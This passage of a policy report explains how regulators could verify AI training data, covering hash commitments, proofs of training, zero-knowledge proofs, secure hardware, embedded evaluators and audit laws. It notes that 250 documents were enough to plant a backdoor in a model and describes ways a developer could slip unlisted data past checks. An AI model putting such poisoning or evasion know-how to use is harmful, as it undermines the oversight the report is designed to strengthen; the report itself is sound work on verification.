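2. It combines them in pairs. For 12 and 30, $3\times12+7\times30=246$, which gives 46. For 47 and 81, $3\times47+7\times81=708$, which gives 08.
3. It combines those two results. $3\times46+7\times8=194$, so the root is 94.
4. It sends 94 to the regulator, who records the date. Training begins.
5. Months later, the regulator asks for the third document. The developer hands it over with two other numbers, 81 and 46.
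6. The regulator computes the document's fingerprint, 47, and combines it with 81 to get 08. It then combines 46 with 08 and gets 94, which matches.

If the developer had altered the document so that its fingerprint was 48, the regulator would get 11 instead of 08, and a root of 15. With this simple rule, a dishonest developer could easily find another document that leads to 94, but nobody knows how to do that with a modern hash such as SHA-256.

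The developer can also prove that a document is absent. If the document's fingerprint is 60, the developer shows that 47 and 81 are next to each other in the list. This works only if the whole list is in order, which the regulator can check from the fingerprints without seeing any text.

The method also works for a large corpus. To prove that one of a billion documents is present, the developer needs to supply only about 30 hashes, because each level of the tree has half as many hashes as the level below it. At 32 bytes each, those 30 hashes total less than a kilobyte.

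To let the regulator confirm that a filter was applied, the developer would send it three hashes: one for the data before filtering, one for the filter program and one for the finished corpus. The regulator would then pick documents at random from the unfiltered data and run the filter on them. If the filter drops 90 out of 1,000, the developer would have to prove that those 90 are absent from the finished corpus. The regulator would also pick documents at random from the finished corpus and ask for proof that they were in the unfiltered data, to catch any that the developer added afterwards. These checks should reveal a dataset that the developer quietly exempted from the filter, but they would usually miss a handful of planted documents.

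Hashes match only identical text, which Shen and colleagues consider the main drawback of hashing. One extra space changes a document's hash, so a developer could prove that a dangerous paper is absent from its data while keeping a nearly identical copy. An official who suspected this would need to search the text itself.

### Proving that training used that corpus

A commitment shows that a corpus existed on a certain date, but the developer could still train on different data. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) propose ways for a developer to convince a verifier that a given model was trained on particular data.

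The developer keeps a transcript of the training run, which includes the data in order, the code, the settings and copies of the model saved during training. It also commits in advance to the random seed, the number that determines every random choice in training, so that it can't search afterwards for choices that support a false account. The verifier picks two consecutive saved copies, trains the earlier one on the data in the transcript and compares the result with the later one. The two won't match exactly, because chips round numbers slightly differently, so the verifier must decide how much difference to allow.

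Choi and colleagues also found a test that needs less computation. A model predicts text better for a short time after training on it. The verifier can therefore check whether each saved copy predicts the data that the transcript places just before it better than data from other points. If the developer trained on something else at that point, the improvement should be missing. Their tests detected a wide range of cheating strategies, in models far smaller than today's largest.

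These tests are better at showing that a developer used the data it listed than at showing that it listed everything. Shen and colleagues point out that an outsider usually has to know what to look for to find unreported data. Repeating part of the training can reveal additions, but only in the part that the verifier repeats. Suppose a developer saved enough copies to divide training into 1,000 equal segments, and a verifier repeats ten of them. If the developer used unlisted data in 100 segments, the chance of catching it is

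$$1-\frac{\binom{900}{10}}{\binom{1000}{10}}\approx0.65.$$

If the developer used unlisted data in only one segment, the verifier has a 1% chance of picking that segment. Even then, the effect of the data might be too small to distinguish from rounding differences. The 250 documents that were enough to plant a backdoor contained about 420,000 tokens, fewer than large models typically process in a single training step.

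A developer that doesn't want to show a verifier its data could use a zero-knowledge proof, which proves mathematically that each training step used only data from the committed corpus, without revealing the data or the model. This would be the strongest evidence, but it takes an enormous amount of computing. *Zero-knowledge proofs of training for deep neural networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) reports taking 15 minutes to prove one training step, on 16 examples, for an image model with 10 million parameters. Leading language models have thousands of times as many parameters and train for many thousands of steps, each on millions of tokens.

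Secure hardware is a faster alternative. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. The chip then signs a statement identifying the program by its hash. If the program also records the hashes of its input and output, the statement can show that a particular filter turned one dataset into another. But the regulator has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the developer has physical possession of the machine, which makes tampering easier. Researchers have broken such protections.

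### What is practical for the largest models

Computing the hashes would take a large developer very little computing time. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens takes up roughly 40 terabytes. At one gigabyte a second, a single processor could hash it in about 11 hours.

Repeating part of the training is expensive but possible. Pretraining Beam would have taken about 170,000 days on a single chip, so repeating 1% of it would take about 1,700 days. The verifier would need the developer's code, similar hardware and people who could run it, and few governments have all of these. The verifier could use the developer's machines instead, but then it would have to trust those machines.

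Zero-knowledge proofs are far too slow for models of this size. Secure hardware is more realistic for filtering than for training, because filtering takes a small fraction of the computing power and doesn't require thousands of chips to work closely together.

The most practical way to check a safety filter is probably to combine hash commitments with random checks of the filtering, then test the base model. None of this requires a regulator to repeat the training. But a hash can't show what a document means or whether it is dangerous, so a developer could commit to a corpus without knowing whether it contains personal data.

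### People inside the companies

Mathematical checks also can't show why a developer chose a filter or whether its labels made sense, but someone who works inside the company can ask. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had been working there with access similar to employees'. Anthropic compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. It can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

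OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group has an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

METR's work at Anthropic shows how useful such access can be. METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's AI research was speeding up, which an outsider with only the public report would have had trouble discovering. But when METR published its own assessment in November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. Details of how a company selects its data could also help competitors, so assessors who examined them might face similar redactions.

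It is unclear how far these arrangements extend to pretraining data. Employee-like access could include filtering code and samples of the corpus, but METR's November assessment covered the pace of research. Checking a filter would require different records and someone who can recognise a dangerous biology paper. At OpenAI, such a check would depend on whether the assessor's agreed scope includes the data. Both companies also entered these arrangements voluntarily.

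Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of the most advanced models, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If the auditors measure a developer against its own safety framework, they will have a reason to examine a data filter only when the framework relies on one. A developer could therefore avoid having its filter examined by leaving it out of the framework.

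Timing could also limit what the auditors can verify. Some of the models they examine in 2028 will probably have begun training earlier. A developer can compute the hash of an old corpus at any time, but the hash rules out later changes only if someone else received it before training.

### Reporting whole datasets to the government

Hausenloy and colleagues' 2024 proposal would go further than any of these arrangements by giving a government auditor the full datasets of developers above some threshold. Data vendors, which sell training data to developers, would also have to report, and would have to check who their customers are.

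Including vendors in the reporting would give the auditor two records of the same sale. If a vendor reported selling 10,000 expert-written answers about virology to a developer whose own report didn't list them, the auditor could ask the developer about the omission. Food regulators and data protection officials usually have no such second record. Vendor reports wouldn't help the auditor check data that a developer scraped or generated itself.

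Copying the data would be easier than keeping it safe. Forty terabytes of text fits on a few hard drives, though images and video need far more space. A government store containing the corpora of several leading companies would attract spies and thieves. It might also contain illegal images, as downloaded copies of LAION-5B's images did. The auditor could avoid most of these risks by examining the data on the developer's premises.

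Hiring experts is the larger expense. Shen and colleagues argue that governments shouldn't require disclosures that nobody can verify unless they also create the authorities and infrastructure to do so. They note that US agencies couldn't keep up with food labels even with many expert scientists on staff. They also warn against burdening small companies without changing what large ones do. A threshold would protect small developers, but a rule for vendors might burden many small businesses.

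The trade-secret objection is weaker here than in xAI's lawsuit, because the information would go to the government in confidence. Companies would still have to trust officials not to leak it.

Full access is most valuable for finding problems that nobody has thought of yet. Thiel could search LAION-5B for abuse images, and Human Rights Watch could search it for children's photos, because the whole dataset was available. No list of required facts would have covered both. But an auditor doesn't need to hold every corpus to make such searches possible. The government could require developers to deposit a root hash before training, keep the data for a fixed period, and open it to inspection when someone has a specific reason to look.
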